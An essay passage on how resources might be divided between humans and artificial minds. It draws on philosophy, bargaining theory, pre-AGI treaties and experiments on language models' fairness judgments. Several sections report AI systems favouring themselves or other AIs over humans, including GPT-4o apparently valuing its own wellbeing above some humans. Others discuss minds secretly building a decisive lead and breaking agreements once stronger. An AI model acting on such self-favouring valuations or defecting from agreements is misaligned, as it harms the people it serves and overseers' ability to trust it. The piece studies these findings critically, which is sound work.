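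Suppose two sisters are given unequal shares of some money. Frankfurt, who defends sufficiency, would say that the sister with less has no serious complaint if she really has enough. An egalitarian would say that she does, because the money belonged to neither sister before and nobody has given a reason for the difference. Egalitarians can say the same about unclaimed stars, to which humans and artificial minds might have equal claims.

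There could be a good reason for this division, however, if the richer sister had to support 9,999 other people as well as herself, because the shares would then be roughly equal per person. Similarly, 0.01 percent is an equal share for 8.2 billion humans if there are about 82 trillion artificial minds. With one trillion minds, equal shares would give humans about 80 times as much as policy C. With a million billion minds, 0.01 percent would be more than an equal share. Whether policy C is generous or mean therefore depends on how many minds there are and whether each copy counts.

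Some philosophers care less about the size of shares than about how the parties relate to each other. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and let people live as equals, not to compensate everyone for bad luck. On this view, humans could have a tiny share without injustice, provided that they weren't at the mercy of artificial minds. It would be worse for humans to hold ten million stars only with the artificial minds' permission than to hold a thousand by right, under courts that both sides obeyed.

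Artificial minds might also have a complaint. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the same energy supports 120 times as much digital life as human life. At that ratio, the energy that feeds 8.2 billion people, a tiny fraction of a galaxy's power, could run almost a trillion digital minds. People who think we have no duty to create new happy beings would say these possible minds have no claim. The complaint is much more serious if the minds already exist and will be switched off for lack of power while humans hold millions of unused stars.

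Humans who want little might therefore do best to trade away most of a large claim. If they are entitled to half of the galaxy but could never use it, they can give up nearly all of it for things that matter more to them, such as Earth, the Sun and a veto over changes to the agreement. Because they gave up a claim in return for these terms, they can object if the other side breaks them.

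## What people and AI systems choose when they divide things

An agreement between humans and artificial minds is more likely to last if both sides can accept it, so it helps to know what each would choose. Experiments can show which rules people would accept and which rules an AI system applies when asked to allocate something, but they can't show which rule is fair. For example, if nine in ten people wanted to give artificial minds nothing, a negotiator would need to know that, but it wouldn't refute the argument for equal shares.

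Most of the experiments on AI test language models, the systems behind chatbots, on dividing things among humans.

### Language models as dividers

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models ten problems that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had put to people in 2007. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) all date from 2024 and are now several generations old. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

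In one problem, three people share three items and 5 units of money. The table shows what each item is worth to each person.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Bob | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Cat | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose Ann gets item 1, Bob item 2 and Cat item 3. If Bob also gets the money, everyone ends up with 45, but Cat envies Ann because Cat values item 1 at 50. If Cat gets the money instead, nobody envies anyone, but Ann ends up with 45, Bob with 40 and Cat with 50. The highest possible combined total is 140, which requires giving Cat items 1 and 3 and leaves Ann with at most the money.

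Among people, 55.1 percent chose the division that gives everyone 45, and 12.7 percent chose the envy-free division. GPT-4o chose the equal division in 8 percent of its answers and never chose the envy-free one. Gemini chose the equal division in 2 percent of its answers and the envy-free one in 4 percent, and the other two models never chose either. In a different problem, where no division was both equal and envy-free, 32.6 percent of people chose perfect equality. GPT-4o did so once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

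Across the ten problems, the models mostly gave efficient divisions, even when these were very unequal. They described handing out items one at a time to whoever valued them highly, and their explanations often contained mistakes in comparing values. Calculation errors may therefore explain part of the gap between models and people. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a list of divisions to choose from, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70 percent of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never did. So GPT-4o and Claude choose equal divisions much more often when they can pick one from a list than when they have to work one out.

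Hosseini and Khanna also made the decision-maker one of the recipients. This did not significantly change people's answers, but it did change the models' answers, which sometimes favoured the model's own character and sometimes sacrificed its interests.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested how 20 models, including the newer GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, assigned work over a long period to simulated recipients, who were better off the more work they got. Most of the models put efficiency first and accepted severe inequality. Such a model could leave humans badly off if it divided resources between them and super-beneficiaries, since the utilitarian rule gives humans almost nothing in the 100-unit example. But these tests don't show whether the models would follow the rule that far.

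### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven models and 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada, judge a share instead of choosing a division. Each participant played one of four pirates sharing ten items. In one example, the participant values the whole treasure at $236 and the items they receive at $73. Some questions asked whether the share was acceptable, and others whether the participant wanted to swap with another pirate. The researchers counted a refusal to swap as accepting the share.

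The table gives the percentage of shares accepted by people and by three of the models. Phi-4 is a small open model, DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model from 2025, and GPT-5.6-Terra, from 2026, is the newest model in the study.

| | Sees only own items | Sees everyone's items | Asked "is it acceptable?" | Asked "do you want to swap?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 86 | 73 | 31 |
| Phi-4 | 36 | 69 | 63 | 26 |
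| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 14 | 25 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33 | 19 | 30 | 26 |

(The first two columns cover a narrower set of divisions than the last two.)

The models were generally stricter than people, except about envy-free divisions, which most of them accepted more often than people did. Each model gave the same answer as the person it was matched with between 55 and 67 percent of the time. Newer and larger models did no better, and the small model Phi-4 came closest to the human answers. When the researchers trained Phi-4 further on the human data, it mostly learned to repeat the most common answer.

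When a swap would have benefited both pirates, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80 percent of the time. Some people also accepted swaps that helped the other pirate but left them worse off, which most of the models never did.

If artificial minds behaved like this, they would be reliable trading partners but wouldn't give humans anything out of generosity. A game about pirates is weak evidence of how they would behave, though, because the models were playing a character and had nothing at stake. The models' strictness matters sooner if people use them to negotiate. Han and colleagues warn that a model could reject a deal that the people it represents would have accepted.

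### How much the wording matters

Asking "do you want to swap?" cut people's acceptance rate by more than half and nearly doubled DeepSeek-R1's. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested eight models on 18 dilemmas in two languages and found that the language of the question also matters. Changing the language moved the probability that a model picked a given answer by about 20 percentage points on average, and two to six answers flipped.

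*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates models' attitudes to risk from the probabilities they assign to each option in an investment choice. The models responded coherently to the economic content but were less reliable at ignoring irrelevant features. Anyone who lets a model allocate money also lets it decide how much risk to take. Under Nash's bargaining rule, a negotiator's attitude to risk affects the split, so a model more cautious than its human clients could settle for less than they would have.

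Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether three small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the newest from 2025) contradict themselves when the same case is worded differently. The highest rate of contradiction, 78 percent, came from a case about lying to a mother with dementia. In the only case about dividing resources among the public, a library manager had to choose between busy branches and small ones, and one of 27 pairs of answers was contradictory.

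That is less reassuring than it looks, because 27 pairs are very few and the method is debatable. The researchers translated each answer into formal logic and looked for conflicts. When Llama was told in the library case that small branches would gain more from the money, it called funding them morally right. When it was told instead that an even split would overwhelm the busy branches, it said that favouring those might be justifiable. A person could reasonably change their mind after hearing a new argument, so this isn't clearly a failure of consistency.

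### Divisions between humans and AIs

Economists study fairness with two simple games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, in which case both get nothing.

People often refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, even though refusing loses them money. In a 2003 study by Alan Sanfey and colleagues, 19 people were offered shares of $10. They refused offers of $1 or $2 more often when they thought the offer came from a person than when it came from a computer. People seem to refuse in order to punish someone for treating them badly, and they don't think of a computer as treating them badly. If this habit carried over to artificial minds, humans might accept worse terms from them than from each other.

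The computer in that experiment had no use for the money, so the result is weak evidence of how people would treat a machine with a claim of its own. Dictator games with an AI as the recipient have the same problem. A person who gives it nothing may think it deserves nothing, or only that it can't spend money. Experimenters could avoid this by paying the AI's share to a cause it chooses, as Greenblatt and Fish did when they offered donations to Claude 3 Opus.

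Language models have also played these games. Hosseini and Khanna cite several studies in which models were generous and showed concern for fairness, much as people do. But economists have written about both games for decades, so a model may just be repeating descriptions of human behavior from its training text.

Surveys ask about rights more often than about wealth. In a 2020 study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, 1,270 online participants opposed most of eleven possible rights for future AI systems and robots but supported protecting them from cruelty. In a 2023 survey of American adults, reported by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69 percent supported a ban on creating it, which suggests that many people would rather not have to share with artificial minds at all. Neither result shows how much people would give such minds if they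 existed, and both surveys came before today's AI systems.

### How models trade human welfare against AI welfare

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for the values implied by a model's many small choices. They showed the model two outcomes, asked which it preferred and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, then repeated the question with the order swapped. From the answers they estimated how much utility the model assigned to each outcome.

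For quantities, such as a number of lives or of years in good health, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the quantity, and a and b are numbers estimated separately for each kind of beneficiary. Two quantities are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal, and this gives an exchange rate. GPT-4o, the 2024 model, appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans. It also appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

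These exchange rates are less reliable than they look. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so the model hardly seems to respond to the number of lives. This can inflate the exchange rate. Suppose the curves for two groups have the same a, and their values of b differ by 1. If a is 1, one life in the favoured group is worth 2.7 in the other. If a is 0.25, because the model responds less to numbers, the same gap makes one life worth 55.

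In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the basic method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models' preferences were again consistent, and the estimated rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices that weren't used to estimate them. The researchers were studying whether a model would work harder for something it preferred, and they didn't retest the trade-off between human and AI welfare.

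Researchers asked models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. Telling the models to try hard produced the better entry 76.8 percent of the time, so they could do better work.

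This is good evidence that the preferences don't work like human desires. It is less reassuring about models that divide resources, because dividing resources means choosing between outcomes, which is what the original test measured. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice did follow their measured preferences.

Training also shapes these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in new scenarios. A company could probably use the same method to make a model favour AIs or humans. Models' answers about what artificial minds are owed may therefore reflect their developers' choices more than what the minds would want for themselves.

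Models may also favour one another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in seven situations involving other AI systems. The models often acted as if the other systems could be helped or harmed. Claude showed the most concern, and was the most likely to support an assistant that expressed distress and to give the AIs in its own experiments a way to leave. Such concern could lead an AI that divides resources to give other AIs more, but humans weren't competing with the AIs in these situations, so the results don't show which side a model would favour if they were.

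### Asking a model to simulate the bargain

A model could also work out what the affected parties would agree to, instead of applying its own preferences. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from contractualism, the view that the right rules are those people would agree to under fair conditions. Real negotiations are slow and expensive, so the paper suggests that AI systems use shortcuts, such as following familiar rules in ordinary cases and simulating a negotiation when a case is unusual and the stakes are high.

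They tested this on four models from 2025: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. The bargaining prompt told a model to list everyone involved and the possible actions, then work out what these people would agree to with perfect information and unlimited time. The model had to treat the result as the moral answer, regardless of any other moral views.

The cases were about breaking rules. In one of the stories used to develop the prompts, a stranger offers Hank over a million dollars to do something minor to his neighbour's property, such as sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn. The neighbour would presumably agree in return for part of the money. In an easier case, Hank would get under $20 for breaking all the neighbour's windows. The main test had 240 similar cases about AI agents, such as one where an agent must decide whether to open a protected file when it can't reach the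 owner.

Models that simulated a bargain got nearly every case right but wrote the longest answers. Models that followed rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Models allowed to choose their method had results in between.

Levine and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched the one they had chosen, which in every hard case was to break the rule for everyone's benefit. The bargaining prompt told the models to look for mutual benefit, so the high score mainly shows that they can follow that instruction. The models also only had to answer yes or no. Levine and colleagues suggest Nash's solution as one way to define the ideal agreement, but a model that can tell whether a neighbour would accept some forks in the lawn may not be able to find the Nash split of 100 units.

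A simulated bargain between humans and artificial minds would also need a threat point (what each party gets if they reach no agreement), which the prompt leaves out. The model would have to decide whether to count each copy of a mind as a separate party. The human share depends heavily on both the threat point and how copies are counted.

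## Combining rules and fixing shares in advance

In some cases, each rule used alone gives an answer most people would reject. Maximising total welfare leaves humans with a quarter of a unit, paying by contribution leaves them with nothing once their work is worthless, and giving everyone an equal share lets whichever side copies itself fastest take nearly everything. Most serious proposals therefore mix rules. Gauthier limited threats before allowing bargaining, Dworkin added insurance to his auction, and Shulman and Bostrom's compromise sets aside 0.01 percent for humans and gives super-beneficiaries the rest.

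### A floor, then another rule

Suppose humans receive 5 of the 100 units before anyone divides the rest. If the other 95 go wherever they add most to total welfare, the artificial minds get all of them, because another unit would add only 0.2 to human welfare but 1 to the minds'. Humans end up with 5 units instead of the 0.25 they would get if all 100 were divided this way, and total welfare is about 3 percent lower. If the two sides instead split the 95 units equally, humans get 52.5 in total.

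The result also depends on whether the floor comes on top of the other rule or only makes up a shortfall.

| Rule for dividing the rest | Units to humans with no floor | 5 units first, then the rule | The rule, topped up to 5 if it gives less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total welfare | 0.25 | 5 | 5 |
| Equal halves for the two sides | 50 | 52.5 | 50 |
| Equal shares for 10 humans and 990 minds | 1 | 5.95 | 5 |

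A guaranteed floor can raise a party's bargained share by more than the floor itself. If humans keep 5 units even when talks fail, their threat point rises, and Nash's rule gives them 43.1 units instead of 33.3.

A floor of 5 units saves nobody if humans need 20 to survive. A floor for humanity as a whole could all go to thirty people, so it has to be a guarantee to each person. The minds may need a floor too, since equalising welfare would leave them only 9.5 units. But each new copy of a mind raises the total guaranteed if the floor is per mind, and reduces each mind's share if the floor is for the group. A small floor also leaves most of the resources to the other rule, so it does little to settle disagreements about that rule.

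### Splitting resources between moral theories

Another reason to mix rules is that we don't know which one is right. The usual way to handle this uncertainty is to score each option under each moral theory, take an average weighted by our confidence in each theory, and choose the option with the highest average.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, show how one-sided maximizing expected value can be. Jane is giving away her fortune. She has 60 percent confidence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40 percent in a theory on which the reverse is true. A dollar for deworming scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and a dollar for soup kitchens scores 2.6. To maximize expected value, Jane should therefore give everything to deworming, although she thinks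 there is a 40 percent chance that soup kitchens are the better choice.

A theory considered very unlikely can also determine the decision. Suppose someone has 1 percent confidence that a unit given to artificial minds does 1,000 times as much good as a unit given to humans, and 99 percent confidence that it does no good. The expected good from giving the unit to artificial minds is still 10 times as high. Some philosophers call acting on this calculation fanaticism, and others think it is correct.

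Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest starting from a proportional split, so that Jane gives 60 percent to deworming and 40 percent to soup kitchens. Philanthropists already use a similar method to distribute billions of dollars. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' model, each theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the money and can trade with the others. Suppose Jane is instead torn between a theory on which more births would be better and one on which fewer would be. If each representative spends half the money on its own cause, the effects cancel out. Both would rather pay for malaria nets, so they agree to spend all the money on them.

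Suppose someone has 60 percent confidence in maximising total welfare and 40 percent in giving the two sides equal halves. The first representative controls 60 of the 100 units and gives them to the minds. The second gives all 40 of its units to humans, because the resulting 60–40 split is closer to equal than the 80–20 split that would result if it divided its units evenly. No trade would please both representatives, so the human share is 40.

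Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply Nash's weighted rule directly, with confidence in each theory as its weight. This needs no common scale for the theories. It also makes no difference if someone lists the same theory twice, because the two smaller weights add up to the original one. But theories have no armies or factories, so nothing determines what happens if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several fallbacks, including one that gives each theory its worst outcome among the efficient options. With that fallback, the human share in the example is about 20.5 units, or half of what the trading model gives. (This assumes that the equal-halves theory counts every unit towards equality the same.)

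When the stakes are linear, bargaining between theories rates giving one cause 40 percent of the resources the same as holding a lottery that gives it a 40 percent chance of everything. Few people would consider these equal if the lottery gave humans nothing 60 percent of the time.

The result can also depend on whether people settle decisions together or separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman who is equally confident in two theories and faces two choices. The first choice matters a great deal under one theory and slightly under the other, and the second choice is the reverse. If she settles the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each, and her expected score is 0 under both theories, on a scale from −10 to 10. If she settles them together, she follows each theory on the choice that matters more under it, and scores 9 under both. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people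 should settle together whatever they can decide at one time. That is good advice for dividing Earth, distant galaxies and political power, since a deal on all three leaves more room for trade than three separate deals.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of the averaging method. By the time they published the paper, they thought neither was clearly better. Whichever method people use, they need to decide whose confidence counts, because a company that profits from the work of artificial minds may be very confident that those minds have no claims.

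### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

People can also agree on how to divide resources before they know which side will end up stronger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal that the United States and China could make before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up technical progress.

Each power now holds 10 units. Without a deal, one of them will gain a lead so decisive that it ends up with 10,000 units and the other with 1. Both think their chances are even. Each tenfold increase in resources adds the same value to either power, so the value of an amount is its logarithm to base 10:

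- 10,000 units are worth 4, because 10⁴ is 10,000, and 1 unit is worth 0.
- An even chance of each is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.
- 100 units are also worth 2, so each power would be as happy with 100 units for certain as with the gamble.
- An agreement can give each power 5,000 units, which are worth about 3.7.

Without the deal, each power would also get about 5,000 units on average. The deal is better only because it removes the risk of ending up with almost nothing. Both powers would accept any split that gave them more than 100 units, which leaves 9,800 to negotiate over.

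If one side has a chance p of winning, the gamble is worth 10^(4p) units to it and 10^(4(1−p)) to the other side.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other side would accept | Units left to negotiate over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The gain shrinks because a favourite that is almost sure to win faces little risk, so it will agree only if it gets nearly everything. The weaker side asks for less as its chances fall, but it was already asking for only 100 units, so asking for less frees up almost nothing. The favourite would accept an equal split only if its chance of winning were below about 92.5 percent.

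Delay destroys some of the gain even if nobody can predict which way the odds will move. Suppose the odds are even today, but in a year one side will be a 90 percent favourite. Whichever side that is, the 9,800 units will have shrunk to 6,016. A side that is already ahead may still want to hold out, because its position tends to improve as uncertainty falls. The weaker side can offer it a larger share for signing now, taken from the gain that delay would destroy.

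### Do humans and artificial minds fit this model?

Forethought applies the model to states and suggests it could also cover companies, groups and individuals. Putting humans on one side and artificial minds on the other changes two things.

The minds in the 100-unit example have linear returns, so they value a gamble at its average payoff. An even chance of 10,000 units or 1 is worth 5,000.5 to them, so they would narrowly reject an equal split of 5,000. Humans with logarithmic value would still accept anything above 100. A deal could therefore give humans any amount between 100 and 4,999.5 units. If the minds had a 90 percent chance of winning, the range for humans would be 2.5 to 999.9. Humans still have a great deal to gain from an early agreement, but they need it more than the minds do.

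The harder problem is that the artificial minds may not exist yet. A country like the United States exists both when it signs a treaty and when the treaty takes effect. If humans write an agreement today and later create the minds it binds, only humans will have negotiated it.

A present-day AI system could sign the deal for future minds, but it might have little in common with them, and its developer could have trained it to give a particular answer. A human trustee could represent future minds instead, as guardians represent children in court. This would be better than nothing if the trustee could refuse to sign, but other humans would still appoint the trustee. Minds could have a complaint about a deal even if humans would not have created them without it. Few people would excuse parents for signing away their daughter's wages before conceiving her, even if they would not have had her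 otherwise.

We could instead return to the neutral party from Dworkin's insurance, who doesn't yet know whether it will be human or artificial. Forethought compares early deals to this "veil of ignorance", though real negotiators know who they are, just not how they will fare. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people behind the veil would choose whatever gives the highest total welfare, suitably weighted, while Rawls argued that they would protect whoever ends up worst off. If we can compare the two sides' welfare, humans in the 100-unit example get 0.25 units under Harsanyi's answer and 90.5 under Rawls's.

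Experiments suggest that people choose something in between. In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups of students to agree on a rule for dividing income before they knew what they would earn. Most groups chose to maximise average income above a guaranteed floor, and hardly any chose Rawls's rule. But the experiments included no artificial minds, and the students were playing for small sums.

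### A percentage or a fixed amount

An agreement made before an intelligence explosion has to work for a total amount of resources that nobody can predict. Suppose humans are entitled to either 5 units or 5 percent of the total.

| Total | Promise of 5 units | Promise of 5 percent | Whichever is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 (25% of the total) | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 5 (0.05% of the total) | 500 | 500 |

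The fixed amount protects humans if things go badly, and the percentage lets them share in growth. The fixed amount also becomes easier for the minds to honour as the total grows, since it falls from 5 percent of everything to 0.05 percent. But it doesn't grow with the human population, and if it is a sum of money, the minds could bid up the price of food and land until the money buys very little. A promise of particular land, water and energy would be safer.

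Taking the larger of the two isn't necessarily the best compromise. Forethought describes a deal between a cautious person and one who doesn't mind risk, and humans could take the first role and artificial minds the second. Suppose the total is equally likely to be 200 or 20 units, and each side is due half. Humans give the minds 30 of their 100 units if the total is large, and the minds give humans 8 of their 10 if it is small. Humans then have 70 or 18 units, which they value as much as a guaranteed 35.5, up from 31.6 without the deal. The minds have 130 or 2, which raises their average from 55 to 66.

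Humans would hold 90 percent of a small total and 35 percent of a large one. If returns diminish for humans but not for the minds, both can gain when the human percentage falls as the total grows. The minds can accept this bargain only if they can live on 2 units when the total is small.

### Why would the stronger side keep its word?

Suppose each side holds 5,000 units under the agreement, and one of them considers a fight that would leave it with either 10,000 units or 1. If it values resources logarithmically, it should fight only if its chance of winning is above about 92.5 percent. If it values them linearly, a chance of about 50 percent is enough. An agreement with minds that value resources linearly is therefore much more fragile than one with the same terms between two human governments.

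As in Salib and Goldstein's conflict game, courts can't enforce such an agreement, and a bad reputation or trade sanctions mean little to a side that is about to control everything. Forethought considers several substitutes:

- The two sides could grow in step and punish small violations, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with arms-control treaties. Each would have to be able to see what the other was doing, no single violation could be decisive, and both would have to care about the future.
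- Each side could hand enforcement to AI systems that punish any violation, including violations by their owner. Such systems raise the problems of commitment and extortion discussed under threat points.
- The two sides could build a neutral enforcer together, perhaps a military force run by AI.
- They could merge important functions, as the members of the European Union merged trade policy, so that a break would hurt both.

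Forethought is unsure whether these would work but "more hopeful than not". They look weaker between humans and artificial minds. Growing in step would require the minds to hold themselves back to a human pace, and they might be able to build a decisive lead in secret. A neutral AI enforcer would itself be an artificial mind, or something close to one. Merging functions protects humans only while the minds need something humans do.

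### Should the terms be open to revision?

People who sign early will know very little about what they are signing. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government handed out vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the country's wealth. Humans who sold their claim to distant stars for a few years of comfort might regret it in the same way and have no wages to buy it back.

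One safeguard is to set a date for reviewing the terms. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. But a review helps whoever has become stronger. Suppose the powers in Forethought's example split everything equally, and one of them had become a 99 percent favourite by the time the deal expired. That power would demand at least 9,120 of the 10,000 units. Because both sides would know the date in advance, they might also race to be ahead by then.

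Other safeguards do less to reward strength. An agreement could limit how much of a future claim anyone may trade away, perhaps to 10 percent. It could also let a trusted judge cancel terms that were foolish given what people knew when they signed, but not terms that just turned out badly. A sensible mixture would protect each person's guaranteed minimum from later votes and leave the division of everything above it open to review.

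Terms can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Forethought describes bets on which theory of consciousness further research will support, with an AI that both parties trust as the judge. Humans and artificial minds could divide resources in a similar way. In an earlier example, someone who saw a 30 percent chance that the minds had any claim gave them 37.5 units as a hedge. A conditional agreement could instead give them 66.7 units, their share under Nash's rule, if researchers conclude that they have moral status, and nothing if researchers conclude that they don't. Finding an impartial judge would be difficult, because an AI might have an interest in the answer, and so might the humans who would have to give up resources.

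### A good deal that may be unjust to carry out

Suppose two farmers agree in spring to pool their harvests. If hail ruins one farm, the other farmer owes half of her crop, because she accepted the bargain and might have been the one who needed it. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that an agreement between humans and artificial minds would be so simple. Even if a compromise looks attractive to everyone beforehand, it can be wrong to take the steps it later requires. Minds created after the agreement never accepted it and never faced the risk it insured against. Honouring it might mean protecting stars that humans don't use and denying these minds energy they need.

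Some measures easily pass the test from the garden-waste example, which asks whether we would accept the same treatment of humans. If ten thousand new settlers arrived on an island every day, few people would think that the islanders had to give up their homes. Letting the settlers starve while most of the island stood empty would be much harder to defend.

Shulman and Bostrom nevertheless think that preserving human property and some human privileges could be defensible as a practical compromise that takes moral uncertainty seriously and reduces conflict, whether or not it is the best arrangement in moral theory. They think the case is stronger if the artificial minds endorse it. This defence doesn't require humans to show that they deserve what they have, which would be difficult for people who inherited it or claimed it first.

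But the defence may weaken with time. Doubt about what artificial minds are owed is a reason to hedge, but not if later generations become sure that the minds have equal claims. The wish to avoid a war may also disappear once one side is far stronger than the other. Humans would then be relying on the promise alone, and minds that had no part in making it could reasonably ask why it binds them.
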